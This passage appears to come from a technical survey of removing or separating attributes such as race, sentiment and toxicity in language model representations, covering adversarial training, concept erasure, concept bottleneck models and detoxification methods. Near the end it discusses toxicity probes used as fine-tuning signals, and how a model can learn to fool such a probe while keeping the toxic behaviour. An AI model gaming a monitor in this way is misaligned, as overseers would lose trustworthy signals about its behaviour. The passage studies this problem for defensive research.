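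Strengthening the adversary reduced leakage only sometimes. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, making the adversary's hidden layer up to 27 times larger did not reduce the leakage. Raising the adversarial weight to 5 left the sentiment classifier performing at chance. Using five adversaries with different random starting points reduced the recovery of race to 54.8 per cent, the best result for that pair, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task.

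When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, a single adversary reduced recovery of race from 73.5 to 60.6 per cent, but larger adversaries left it at 63.8 per cent or more. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6 per cent, but accuracy on sentiment fell by eight points. The new classifiers were trained on balanced tweets, so they could not score well just by inferring race from sentiment.

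### Removal that damages the wrong feature

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma prove that removal can fail even when the attribute and the task features are in separate coordinates and the attribute's coordinates alone can classify every text correctly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest texts. If the task features also separate those texts, the probe can widen its margin by using them.

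Suppose the first coordinate records toxicity and the second records whether a text mentions a group. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1 on the four texts in the table. Weights proportional to (2, 1) give a margin of 1.12, so a probe trained to maximize the margin learns those weights instead. The last column shows the result of projecting out the direction (2, 1), which is the first step of iterative nullspace projection.

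| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly toxic, group | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Slightly non-toxic, no group | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Very toxic, no group | (3, −0.5) | (0.8, −1.6) |
| Very non-toxic, group | (−3, 0.5) | (−0.8, 1.6) |

A correct edit would set the first coordinate to zero and leave the second unchanged. This edit deletes the group mention from the first two texts and leaves toxicity visible in the other two. Another projection along the remaining line would delete everything.

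Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for adversarial training. An encoder that keeps the attribute can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that removes it, while giving the task classifier a wider margin. Under some further assumptions, the encoder that keeps the attribute also has a lower total loss, so training favours it.

The proofs assume a frozen representation and linear classifiers, but the experiments fine-tune the text encoder RoBERTa. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". Repeated projection was applied to a classifier that did not use these words, and reduced it to guessing whenever the attribute and the task were correlated. Adversarial training reduced an ordinary classifier's reliance on negation words, but far from completely, and it made a classifier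 that had ignored them start to use them. In two collections of tweets, adversarial training made no significant difference.

Kumar and colleagues also criticise the fresh-classifier test. A recoverable attribute may be one that the model never uses, and features needed for the task may predict the attribute by themselves. In the earlier collection of 100 comments, a perfect record of group mention predicts toxicity 80 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent is the right baseline there. They propose measuring use instead, on the examples that break the correlation:

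spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|

If the clean classifier gets 80 per cent of these examples right and the tested one gets 60 per cent, the score is 0.25. This is a better measure for someone who wants fair predictions, but the fresh-classifier test is still the right one for removal, as long as the baseline allows for correlations.

### Partial removal and newer methods

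Adversarial training removes some information, but other methods can remove more. LEACE prevents any linear classifier from recovering the attribute on the data used to fit it, which no adversary in these experiments achieved. When He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from four image models, a linear probe scored exactly at chance on the fitting data, but a small neural network still recovered facial attributes from new images. Among images with the same task label, the network scored 0.86 to 0.90 at telling the attribute's values apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LEACE had removed less than 10 per cent of this leakage.

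Nonlinear erasure has improved with LEOPARD, a method introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025). It projects vectors into fewer dimensions while matching the distributions of vectors with different attribute values. In some settings, including gender in word vectors, new classifiers then predicted the attribute with nearly random accuracy. The attribute was harder to recover when LEOPARD kept fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure also leaves less room for other information.

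The most relevant recent test on language models is in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Idan Simai, Shauli Ravfogel and Uri Shaham. They train an autoencoder on hidden states from a frozen model. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a code z, and the decoder has to rebuild h from z and the attribute label c. The loss is

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c)

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if z and c are independent, given a suitable choice of settings. There is no adversary to fool. The decoder already receives the attribute, so z only needs to hold everything else.

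On short biographies encoded by BERT, new classifiers predicted gender correctly about 56 per cent of the time, roughly chance, and profession about 74 per cent of the time. With Obliviator, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, profession accuracy was 56 to 61 per cent at the same level of gender leakage. Removal was less complete on LLaMA-3.2-1B, where gender accuracy was still about 63 per cent when profession accuracy was 81 per cent. These results improve on the adversaries of 2018, but complete removal still shouldn't be assumed without a test.

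### Rewriting without a separated code

If adversarial autoencoders leave so much of the attribute in the content code, do they need to remove it at all? Li and colleagues avoided the problem by separating words instead of vectors. They counted how often each phrase of up to four words occurred in positive and negative sentences, and treated it as a marker of negative sentiment if

(negative count + 1) / (positive count + 1)

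exceeded a threshold, set at 15 for Yelp. A phrase that occurs 50 times in negative reviews and twice in positive ones scores 17, so it counts. The system deletes the markers, finds a similar sentence with the target sentiment, and uses a neural network to combine that sentence's markers with the remaining words.

A rewrite counted as successful if human judges gave it at least 4 out of 5 for grammar, content and the target attribute. Averaged over two sets of reviews and one of image captions, the system succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the best adversarial model. This is good evidence against the adversarial models, but the system depends on attributes having distinctive phrases, so it would work poorly on abuse that contains no abusive words.

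Subramanian and colleagues kept a single entangled code and trained the decoder to override the attribute in it. They used back-translation, a technique from machine translation:

1. Encode a positive review and decode it with the label "negative", which produces a rough negative version.
2. Encode the negative version and decode it with the label "positive".
3. Train the model to make this second output match the original review.

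The code in step 2 may contain negative sentiment, but the correct answer is positive. The decoder can therefore succeed only by following the label when the two disagree. Write e for the encoder, d for the decoder, x for the review, y for its label and ỹ for the randomly chosen new label. The loss is

−log p(x | e(d(e(x), ỹ)), y)

plus an ordinary reconstruction loss, for which the model has to restore a review with missing and shuffled words. The gradient does not pass through the words generated in step 1, which avoids the difficulty that led Hu and colleagues to use mixtures of words.

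The table shows their comparison on Yelp. BLEU measures how many word sequences a rewrite shares with one written by a person.

| Model | Intended sentiment (%) | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 72 | 6.8 | 53.0 |
| Fu and colleagues, separate decoders | 52 | 11.3 | 90.1 |
| Fu and colleagues, style vector | 18 | 16.7 | 56.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | 85 | 20.6 | 232.0 |
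| Subramanian and colleagues, adversarial | 71 | 15.7 | 35.1 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, back-translation | 85 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

The last two models also differ in whether the decoder can attend to separate parts of the input, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to back-translation alone. A more careful comparison changed one component at a time. Removing back-translation from the full model reduced success on this test from 80 to 69 per cent and BLEU from 25.8 to 16.4. Adding an adversary to the full model reduced them slightly, to 78 per cent and 25.1. On longer reviews, the adversary hardly changed success but made the rewrites share less wording with the input. Trying to remove sentiment from the code therefore did not improve the results and may have made them worse.

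### Editing an entangled code with a classifier

Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, did not even give the decoder a label. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct sentences and then a separate classifier to predict the attribute from the code z. To rewrite a sentence, they repeatedly change its code by

z ← z − ω ∇L(C(z), y′)

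where C is the classifier, y′ the target label, L the classification loss and ω the step size. They stop when the classifier's output is close enough to the target, then decode the result. If C were a single logistic layer, each step would be −ω(p − y′)w, the same push as from a frozen discriminator. But here the push changes the code of one sentence and leaves the model's weights alone.

The method starts with small steps and tries larger ones only if the small ones fail, to preserve as much of the sentence as possible. Step size also controls the strength of the change. At one setting "really good service and food." became "very good food but service is terrible!", and at a higher setting it became "bad service and food!"

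Fan, Li and Wei (2022) retested the method in *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* and got much weaker results. Each cell gives the percentage of Yelp rewrites with the intended sentiment, then BLEU, then perplexity.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 72.3 / 9.1 / 50.8 | 74.7 / 6.8 / 71.6 |
| Fu and colleagues, separate decoders | 50.2 / 14.5 / 84.5 | 53.7 / 11.2 / 95.1 |
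| Fu and colleagues, style vector | 10.2 / 21.1 / 47.9 | 17.9 / 16.7 / 76.0 |
| Gradient editing | 95.4 / 24.6 / 46.2 | 88.2 / 9.6 / 130.2 |

Gradient editing still changed sentiment more reliably than the adversarial models in the second test, but its text was the least fluent. In both studies, human judges nevertheless rated its output on Yelp higher for sentiment, content and grammar than that of the adversarial models included. The ranking seems fairly safe, but the size of the advantage seems uncertain.

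Fan and colleagues also found that an edit can change the classifier's prediction while the decoder still writes exactly the same sentence, which is a problem for any method guided by a classifier. Such an edit exploits a weakness in the classifier, much as a tiny change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier that compares a code with several labelled examples was more resistant to this. Together with a contrastive loss for content, it raised success from 88.2 to 91.0 per cent and lowered perplexity to 100.8.

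### What separation is still useful for

Back-translation and gradient editing show that rewriting does not require a code free of the attribute. In the hate speech tests of Samanta and colleagues, editing an entangled code worked far better than using the adversarially split code. But these comparisons mostly measure the target attribute and general similarity to the input, so they are a weak test of whether a method can change one attribute without changing others. Wang and colleagues controlled sentiment towards five aspects of a beer at once, with 87 to 91 per cent success, but they made all five positive or all five negative. Their test therefore does not show whether changing the sentiment about taste would leave the sentiment about aroma unchanged.

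Leakage can also spoil control when a model combines codes from different sources. In *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) studied image autoencoders with one code for the class and another for style. Training pushed the overall distribution of style codes towards a bell curve, as in a VAE, but this does not prevent leakage. For example, if every toxic text had a positive value and every non-toxic text a negative one, the values could still form a perfect bell curve. On handwritten digits, a linear probe recovered the digit from the style code 74 to 100 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

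In one of the models, drawing the style code at random produced the requested digit only 16 per cent of the time. Matching each digit's style codes separately to the bell curve reduced the probe's accuracy from 100 to 43 per cent and raised correct generation to 66 per cent. Even here, using the entanglement worked better than trying to remove it, since drawing the style code from values typical of the requested digit raised correct generation to 97 per cent without retraining.

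For toxicity, separation also seems to help control only a little so far. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham used their autoencoder to steer the language model Qwen2.5-7B on RealToxicityPrompts. They decoded each hidden state's code once as toxic and once as non-toxic, and added the difference to the hidden state. At similar relevance to the prompt, toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, compared with 0.076 for adding a fixed vector and 0.078 for matching the means and covariances of the two classes. Perplexity was slightly better, at 3.81 against 4.03 and 3.94. With stronger steering, its perplexity advantage over matching was larger, but toxicity was about the same.

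Separation does matter for inspection. A decoder that can override dialect doesn't help an auditor find out whether a decision depends on the author's dialect, because the decision may use the hidden representation directly. Separation also matters for concept bottleneck models, which reserve parts of a network for named attributes so that people can read and change them. If information about an attribute is also present elsewhere in the network, changing the reserved part may not change everything that depends on the attribute.

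A model's output is poor evidence about what its hidden states contain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined language models trained to forget particular texts. It fitted new decoders to the hidden states at each layer, using some of the "forgotten" material. These decoders could recover other parts of that material, even from models that failed multiple-choice questions about it. Similarly, a detoxified model may produce non-toxic text while its hidden states still contain information about toxicity, so a monitor that reads those states needs to be tested separately from the model's output.

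## Experiments that add a discriminator to a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model already writes fluently, so researchers can add a discriminator to one instead of training an autoencoder on reviews. Kwak and colleagues used a cooperative discriminator, which trains a small new block to make toxicity easy to detect. The later Concept Bottleneck Large Language Model reserves a few neurons for named attributes and trains an adversarial discriminator on the neurons beside them. Both methods gave researchers more control over the text, but it is much less clear what they show about the hidden states.

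### A projection block on top of GPT-2

Kwak and colleagues call their design the Attribute-Discriminative Language Model (ADLM). They froze the smallest GPT-2, including its output matrix, and inserted one new transformer block, the projection block, just before that matrix. Each label a, "toxic" or "non-toxic", has a learned vector z_a, which they place in front of the text's hidden states before the new block processes them:

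h̄₁ … h̄ₜ = Projection(z_a, h₁ … hₜ)

The output matrix then computes the next-token scores from h̄ₜ, and the discriminator predicts the label from the sum of all the h̄ vectors. Training changes only the label vectors, the projection block and the discriminator, which take the model from 124 to 131 million parameters. The loss has three terms:

- **Next-token loss:** −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a), the usual loss with the label as an extra input.
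- **Discriminator loss:** −log P(a | h̄₁ + … + h̄_T), which is low when the label is easy to read.
- **Drift penalty:** (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)², where θ* is the projection block's weights after training without the discriminator. The Fisher information Fⱼ is large for weights that matter most to the predictions.

Kwak and colleagues took their training text from Jigsaw's competition data. A comment counted as toxic if more than half its annotators called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none did. This leaves out the comments in between, so the two classes are easier to tell apart than they would be on a real forum. There were 1.4 million non-toxic comments and 160,000 toxic ones, and they balanced the two classes during training.

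To generate text, they run the projection block twice at every step, once with each label. Let o⁺ be a token's score with the non-toxic label and o⁻ its score with the toxic label. The final score is

o′ = o⁺ − α · max(0, o⁻ − o⁺)

with α = 4. A swear word that scores 2 with the non-toxic label and 3 with the toxic one ends up at −2. Its odds against any token without a penalty fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A token that scores at least as high with the non-toxic label keeps its score.

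The cut-off at zero is slightly arbitrary, because adding a constant to all the scores from one pass can change which tokens receive a penalty without changing that pass's probabilities. Comparing log-probabilities would avoid this.

Two earlier methods also compare toxic and non-toxic predictions, but take them from separate language models. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, fine-tunes one model on toxic text and another on non-toxic text, and adds the difference between their scores to those of the original model:

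o′ = o_base + α(o_non-toxic − o_toxic)

GeDi, which Krause and colleagues introduced in the same year, trains a second language model on texts that begin with a label, and turns its predictions into a classifier with Bayes' rule. If the two labels were equally likely at the start,

P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

Suppose the toxic and non-toxic labels are still equally likely given the text so far, and the next word has a probability of 0.005 under the non-toxic label and 0.02 under the toxic one. Choosing it would lower the probability of "non-toxic" from 0.5 to 0.2, so GeDi makes the original model less likely to choose it. A language model that can write under either label is therefore already a discriminator. ADLM's two passes are also already a discriminator, which raises the question of what its added discriminator contributes.

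### Toxicity, fluency and the ablation

Kwak and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic. The table gives the expected maximum toxicity.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Parameters (millions) | Seconds per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 124 | 3.6 |
| GPT-2 with a label before the text | 0.57 | 0.41 | 124 | 3.6 |
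| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.50 | 0.38 | 124 | 3.6 |
| DExperts | 0.42 | 0.28 | 372 | 24.0 |
| GeDi | 0.31 | 0.37 | 709 | 10.5 |
| ADLM | 0.28 | 0.22 | 131 | 5.5 |

ADLM produced the least toxic text on both kinds of prompt, though it was only slightly ahead of GeDi on toxic ones. It also takes little compute, because only the projection block runs twice. PPLM, which uses a classifier's gradient to change hidden states during generation, took 207 seconds per 100 texts. The comparison of sizes is a little unfair to GeDi, which used the medium GPT-2.

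The drop from 0.75 to 0.28 may be exaggerated, because the GPT-2 scores are identical to those Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, and Perspective's scores later drifted downwards. Kwak and colleagues ran GeDi and DExperts themselves, so the comparisons with those methods are more reliable.

On toxic prompts, perplexity was 59 for GPT-2, 96 for DExperts, 160 for ADLM and 201 for GeDi. Removing the drift penalty raised ADLM's perplexity to 192 but lowered its toxicity probability from 0.12 to 0.08, so the penalty improves fluency but somewhat weakens detoxification.

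ADLM did better in human ratings than on perplexity. Forty-five participants rated continuations that ADLM, DExperts and GeDi generated from 20 prompts, on scales from 1 to 5. They found ADLM's text less toxic, more grammatical and more fluent than the others', and about equally coherent. This is reasonable evidence that DExperts' lower perplexity did not mean better writing. But 20 prompts is a small sample, and the study did not include plain GPT-2, so the ratings can't show how much fluency ADLM lost.

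The ablation is the most informative experiment here. It used non-toxic prompts and removed one component at a time.

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| ADLM without class balancing | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| ADLM with all weights trained | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ADLM without the discriminator | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Full ADLM | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Without its discriminator, ADLM still reduced toxicity by 0.20, about two-thirds of the full model's reduction of 0.29. Class balancing mattered more than the discriminator, probably because the decoding rule needs good predictions under the toxic label, and toxic comments are rare. The discriminator seems to help, but the ablation reports toxicity without perplexity. Raising α also lowers toxicity but makes the text less fluent, so a larger α might have produced part of this improvement without any discriminator.

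A version of ADLM for sentiment had more mixed results. It continued 50 per cent of negative prompts positively, compared with 33 per cent for DExperts and 27 per cent for GeDi. But it continued only 45 per cent of positive prompts negatively, compared with about 60 per cent for each of the other two.

Kwak and colleagues also applied the method to DialoGPT, a conversational version of GPT-2. Offensive replies fell from 64 to 7 per cent, while replies that took no position on the conversation rose from 38 to 60 per cent. Not agreeing with insults is an improvement, but the test does not show whether the model also became non-committal about harmless remarks.

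### Reading the label back

Kwak and colleagues attribute ADLM's success to a latent space in which toxic and non-toxic texts are well separated, and they show a plot of the separation. However, the projection block receives the label as an input, so the attention step can copy the label into every hidden state, where the discriminator can read it without using the text.

Suppose the block adds 0.2 to each hidden state along some direction when the label is "toxic" and subtracts 0.2 when it is "non-toxic". Suppose also that hidden states vary along this direction with a standard deviation of 1, independently from token to token. A classifier given one hidden state then predicts the label correctly 58 per cent of the time, and one given the sum over 128 tokens, the length of the training passages, is correct 99 per cent of the time. The discriminator would look almost perfect even though the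 block had learned nothing about toxic language. The individual states for the two labels, which determine the next word, would still overlap heavily.

Two simple tests could settle this. One is to give a toxic comment the "non-toxic" label and check whether the discriminator's output matches the label or the text. The other is to replace both label vectors with the same neutral vector and fit a new classifier to the projected states. Kwak and colleagues report neither test. Their plot is therefore evidence that the hidden states encode the requested label, but it provides hardly any evidence that the block has made the toxicity of the text itself easier to detect.

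The discriminator could still help because its loss trains the block to let the label change every hidden state. The next-token loss does little to encourage this after an abusive opening, because the words already suggest that more abuse will follow. But the changes could be in directions that barely affect the next word, so the drop in toxicity from 0.31 to 0.22 is better evidence of a useful effect than the separation is.

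The next-token loss trains the block on everything that distinguishes toxic comments from non-toxic ones, including their topics, so the label's effect is not limited to toxicity. Suppose the name of a religion is twice as likely under the toxic label, and its score is higher by log 2. With α = 4, the decoding rule divides the odds of that name by 2⁴ = 16, even in a harmless sentence. ADLM's toxicity scores would not reveal this and might improve because of it.

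### Concept neurons and an adversary

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoid feeding the label into the model. They use a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each neuron represents a named attribute, or concept. A few concepts cannot predict every next word, so the team placed an unsupervised layer, whose neurons have no assigned meaning, beside the concept neurons. If aₖ is the activation of concept k and u the output of the unsupervised layer, the score of token y is

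score(y) = Σₖ W_yk aₖ + V_y · u

Each concept's contribution to a token's score is therefore exactly W_yk aₖ, and we can steer the model by overwriting aₖ. But if u also contains a concept such as sports, the model can still predict sports words from u, so overwriting the sports neuron has little effect.

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from u, and trained u to defeat it. The total loss is

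L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W)

where the terms are:

- L_c, the cross-entropy of the concept label as predicted by the concept neurons
- L_t, the next-token loss
- L_e, the negative entropy of the adversary's prediction, which is lowest when the adversary gives every concept the same probability
- L_d, the adversary's own cross-entropy
- R(W), a penalty that shrinks the weights from concept neurons to tokens and sets many of them to zero.

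L_d updates only the adversary. L_c is cooperative and L_e is adversarial, the same pairing that John and colleagues used for the style and content parts of their code. R(W) partly counteracts L_e, because it penalizes predicting words from the concept neurons more than predicting them from u.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on four labelled datasets and used the class labels as concepts. To test steering, they set the target neuron to 100 and the other concept neurons to 0, then generated 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier then classified each text. The table shows the share of texts in the intended class. The chance level is calculated as if unsteered text were spread evenly over the classes.

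| Dataset | Chance | Steering without adversary | Steering with adversary | Perplexity without adversary | Perplexity with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, film review sentiment | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp, review sentiment | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| AGNews, four news topics | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia, 14 categories | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

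The adversary greatly improved steering on every dataset. Without it, steering was two to three times better than chance on AGNews and DBpedia. Sun and colleagues describe steering without the adversary as close to random, which is fair only for SST2.

The adversary made almost no difference to detection. With or without it, the most active concept neuron matched the label of 94 to 99 per cent of test texts. But neurons that detected an attribute did not always control it. On DBpedia without the adversary, the neurons identified the category 99 per cent of the time, but using them to steer generation produced the requested category only 21 per cent of the time.

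Perplexity almost doubled on SST2, from 59 to 116, and rose by 2 to 7 per cent on the other datasets. Sun and colleagues argue that small differences do not matter because the perplexity of disfluent text rises to around 500, but the increase on SST2 is not small. With other base models, steering success ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama2-13B and from 0.62 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B. These models were not tested without the adversary, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

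For toxicity, the team built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two indicate whether the user's query is benign or harmful, and the other two make the reply benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96 per cent of test queries correctly, and its replies matched the requested setting 91 per cent of the time.

The near-perfect detection may be partly due to the data, which combined two collections of queries that could differ in style as well as in harmfulness. The results cannot be compared with ADLM's, because harmful requests, such as questions about killing people, are a different attribute from the abuse that RealToxicityPrompts measures. The study also did not test a version without the adversary or check whether steering changed anything besides toxicity.

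### What stays in the unsupervised layer

Better steering does not prove that u no longer contains the concept. Sun and colleagues do not report fitting a new classifier to u after training, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. Results from adversarial autoencoders are a reason to doubt that the concept is gone, since new classifiers often recovered the attribute after training had reduced the adversary to guessing.

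A linear adversary suits this design better than it suits most others, because u feeds only into a linear layer. If the average u is the same for every concept, its average contribution to each token's score is also the same for every concept. u could still encode the concept nonlinearly, but this would affect the output less than it would in a middle layer.

Removing all information about the concept from u would also make the next word harder to predict. After "the striker's shot hit the", u has to help the model predict "post", and the information that makes "post" likely also indicates that the text is about sport. If the adversary had removed all such information, perplexity should have risen substantially. It barely rose on three of the four datasets, which suggests that much of the information is still in u. The adversary may have stopped u from overriding the concept neurons without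 removing the concept from it.

Information can also leak in the opposite direction, into the concept neurons. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) examined concept layers whose neurons output graded values rather than yes or no. These values carried information about a later task even when the concepts were unrelated to it and the concept layer had been trained first. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron labeled "sports" that also encodes gender, so turning it up would change both attributes.

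This kind of leakage may occur because the concept layer is too small to hold all the information the task requires, an explanation that *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) attributes to Sawada and Nakamura. Adding unsupervised neurons makes room for the remaining information, but those neurons can also encode the concept itself. Sun and colleagues needed an adversary to prevent this. Their loss has no term that directly keeps unrelated information out of the concept neurons.

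The cooperative and adversarial discriminators address different weaknesses. The cooperative loss in ADLM increases the label's effect on the hidden states, which might otherwise be too small. In the concept bottleneck model, the concept can reach the output by two routes, and the adversarial loss weakens the route that steering does not control.

The adversary also seems to matter more in the concept bottleneck model than in ADLM. Without it, the concept bottleneck model kept only 20 to 45 per cent of its steering advantage over chance, whereas ADLM without its discriminator kept about two-thirds of its reduction in toxicity. This comparison is rough because the measures differ.

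Subramanian and colleagues gained nothing from adding an adversary, but back-translation had already trained their decoder to follow the label. Sun and colleagues' model had no such training, so it relied mainly on weakening the competing information. An adversary may therefore be most useful when nothing else trains the model to follow the control.

### Language models built with concept layers

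Researchers have since put concept layers in more parts of the model and trained them on far more text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns concept dimensions at several layers of a transformer instead of at a single stage near the output. The method is designed for understanding text, so the paper does not test control over generation.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, before every MLP, expresses the hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large fixed list, without using labels or a discriminator. A formula generates the directions and guarantees that the absolute cosine between any two is at most 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.045 for the larger model, whose hidden state has d = 2,048 dimensions. Later computation can use only the chosen directions, so there is less doubt about whether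 the model uses them than with directions from an autoencoder fitted after training.

In the reported tests, steering worked better than with sparse autoencoders fitted to an ordinary model. But at 1.3 billion parameters, training took 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually stood for unrelated concepts, so pushing a toxicity feature below zero could introduce something unrelated instead of making the text more polite.

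The largest experiment with labelled concepts is Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens within a block in any order instead of writing strictly from left to right. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, and trained the model from the start to split each hidden state into three parts:

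h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, û is a similar sum for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. Training randomly drops ε so that the model relies on it less.

Steerling uses a covariance penalty instead of an adversary to keep the labelled concepts out of û. The loss includes the squared covariance between every coordinate of k̂ and every coordinate of û. This avoids the risk that a poorly trained adversary misses information left in û, and when all the covariances are zero, no linear formula can predict k̂ from û. But the penalty is an imperfect measure of separation. A nonlinear formula may still predict k̂ when the penalty is zero. The penalty also depends on the scale of the vectors, so halving û divides it by four without removing any information.

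Madsen and colleagues report that representations become more disentangled as models grow. The penalty fell with scale in their smaller models, but the evidence for the 8-billion-parameter model is mixed. Its penalty was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted by a trend based on total computation but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a trend that treated model size and amount of text separately.

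Building the concepts into the model did not make it easy to steer. Near the end of pretraining, the team added the vectors of 72 random concepts to the hidden states, and a language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. Steering failed completely for roughly a third of the rarer concepts, which never activated however strong the intervention.

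The team concluded that the model had never encountered such interventions during training, so they added concept vectors during a later training stage and rewarded the model for activating the concept and favouring words associated with it. In a controlled comparison, this raised the quality of steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 and slightly increased the presence of the concept, from 1.21 to 1.24. As with back-translation, training the model to respond to a control worked better than only giving it a separate representation.

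Suppressing a concept by subtracting its vector caused another problem, because subtraction lowers the scores of related words but raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. When the team suppressed "academic and commercial publishing", the model gave higher scores to "problem" and "breakpoints". They solved this by lowering only the scores of words that the vector promotes, which is the same one-sided rule that ADLM uses for toxic words. The rule prevents the unwanted increases, but it still penalises harmless words that the vector promotes.

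The separation also did not last. The covariance penalty stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third, when the model was trained on more heavily masked text and used its own concept predictions more than the true labels. A revised penalty reduced it from 1.91 to 1.55 in the next stage. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions then raised it to 2.86, although the penalty was still part of the loss.

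## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning signal

Fine-tuning partly undid the separation that Steerling-8B had learned in pretraining. Other researchers deliberately use fine-tuning to change how a model represents an attribute. They vary only what the loss rewards and add no new parts to the model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example texts with the ordinary next-token loss, so the model learns to imitate whatever the examples contain. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability in a frozen copy from before the training. Each answer gets a score, and the loss compares the two scores:

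r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

L_DPO = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The DPO loss is the cross-entropy of a logistic classifier that identifies the preferred answer. DPO therefore trains the language model itself as a discriminator, using its own probabilities to score the answers. At the start both scores are zero and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, making the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely lowers the loss only to 0.626, so training still pushes strongly to widen the gap between them.

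### A toxicity probe as judge or as penalty

Fine-tuning a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to change the probe's output while keeping the behaviour. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz measured how much this happens with linear toxicity probes on Gemma-3-1B. They used the base model, because the instruction-tuned version rarely writes toxic replies, and had it respond to toxic comments from the CivilComments dataset. They trained each probe on layer 20 activations from 500 of the model's responses, since toxicity was easiest to detect at that layer.

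In the DPO runs, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 prompts. A judge scored them, and the least and most toxic of the five became the preferred and the rejected answer. The judge was either a text classifier (Detoxify), one probe, or the average of ten probes. In the SFT runs, the model trained on 10,000 toxic comments, and a frozen probe added a penalty to the loss:

L = L_next-token + λ p(h)

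Here p(h) is the probe's probability of "toxic" for the average hidden state, and λ was 1. The penalty is meant to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

Wehner and Fritz measure how well probes detect toxicity after fine-tuning by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic answer higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, the held-out probes were trained on the original model and not used in the fine-tuning, while the retrained probes were trained on the fine-tuned model.

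| Training | Toxic answers (%) | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier as judge | 11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe as judge | 14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes as judge | 15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe as penalty | 35 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes as penalty | 35 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before fine-tuning, 22 to 23 per cent of answers were toxic. DPO reduced this to 11 per cent when the text classifier, Detoxify, picked the preference pairs, and to 14 per cent when one probe picked them. The difference between the two means little, because each rate comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, and a difference of three answers is within the standard error of about five. Detoxify also graded the final answers, which favours the run in which it had picked the pairs.

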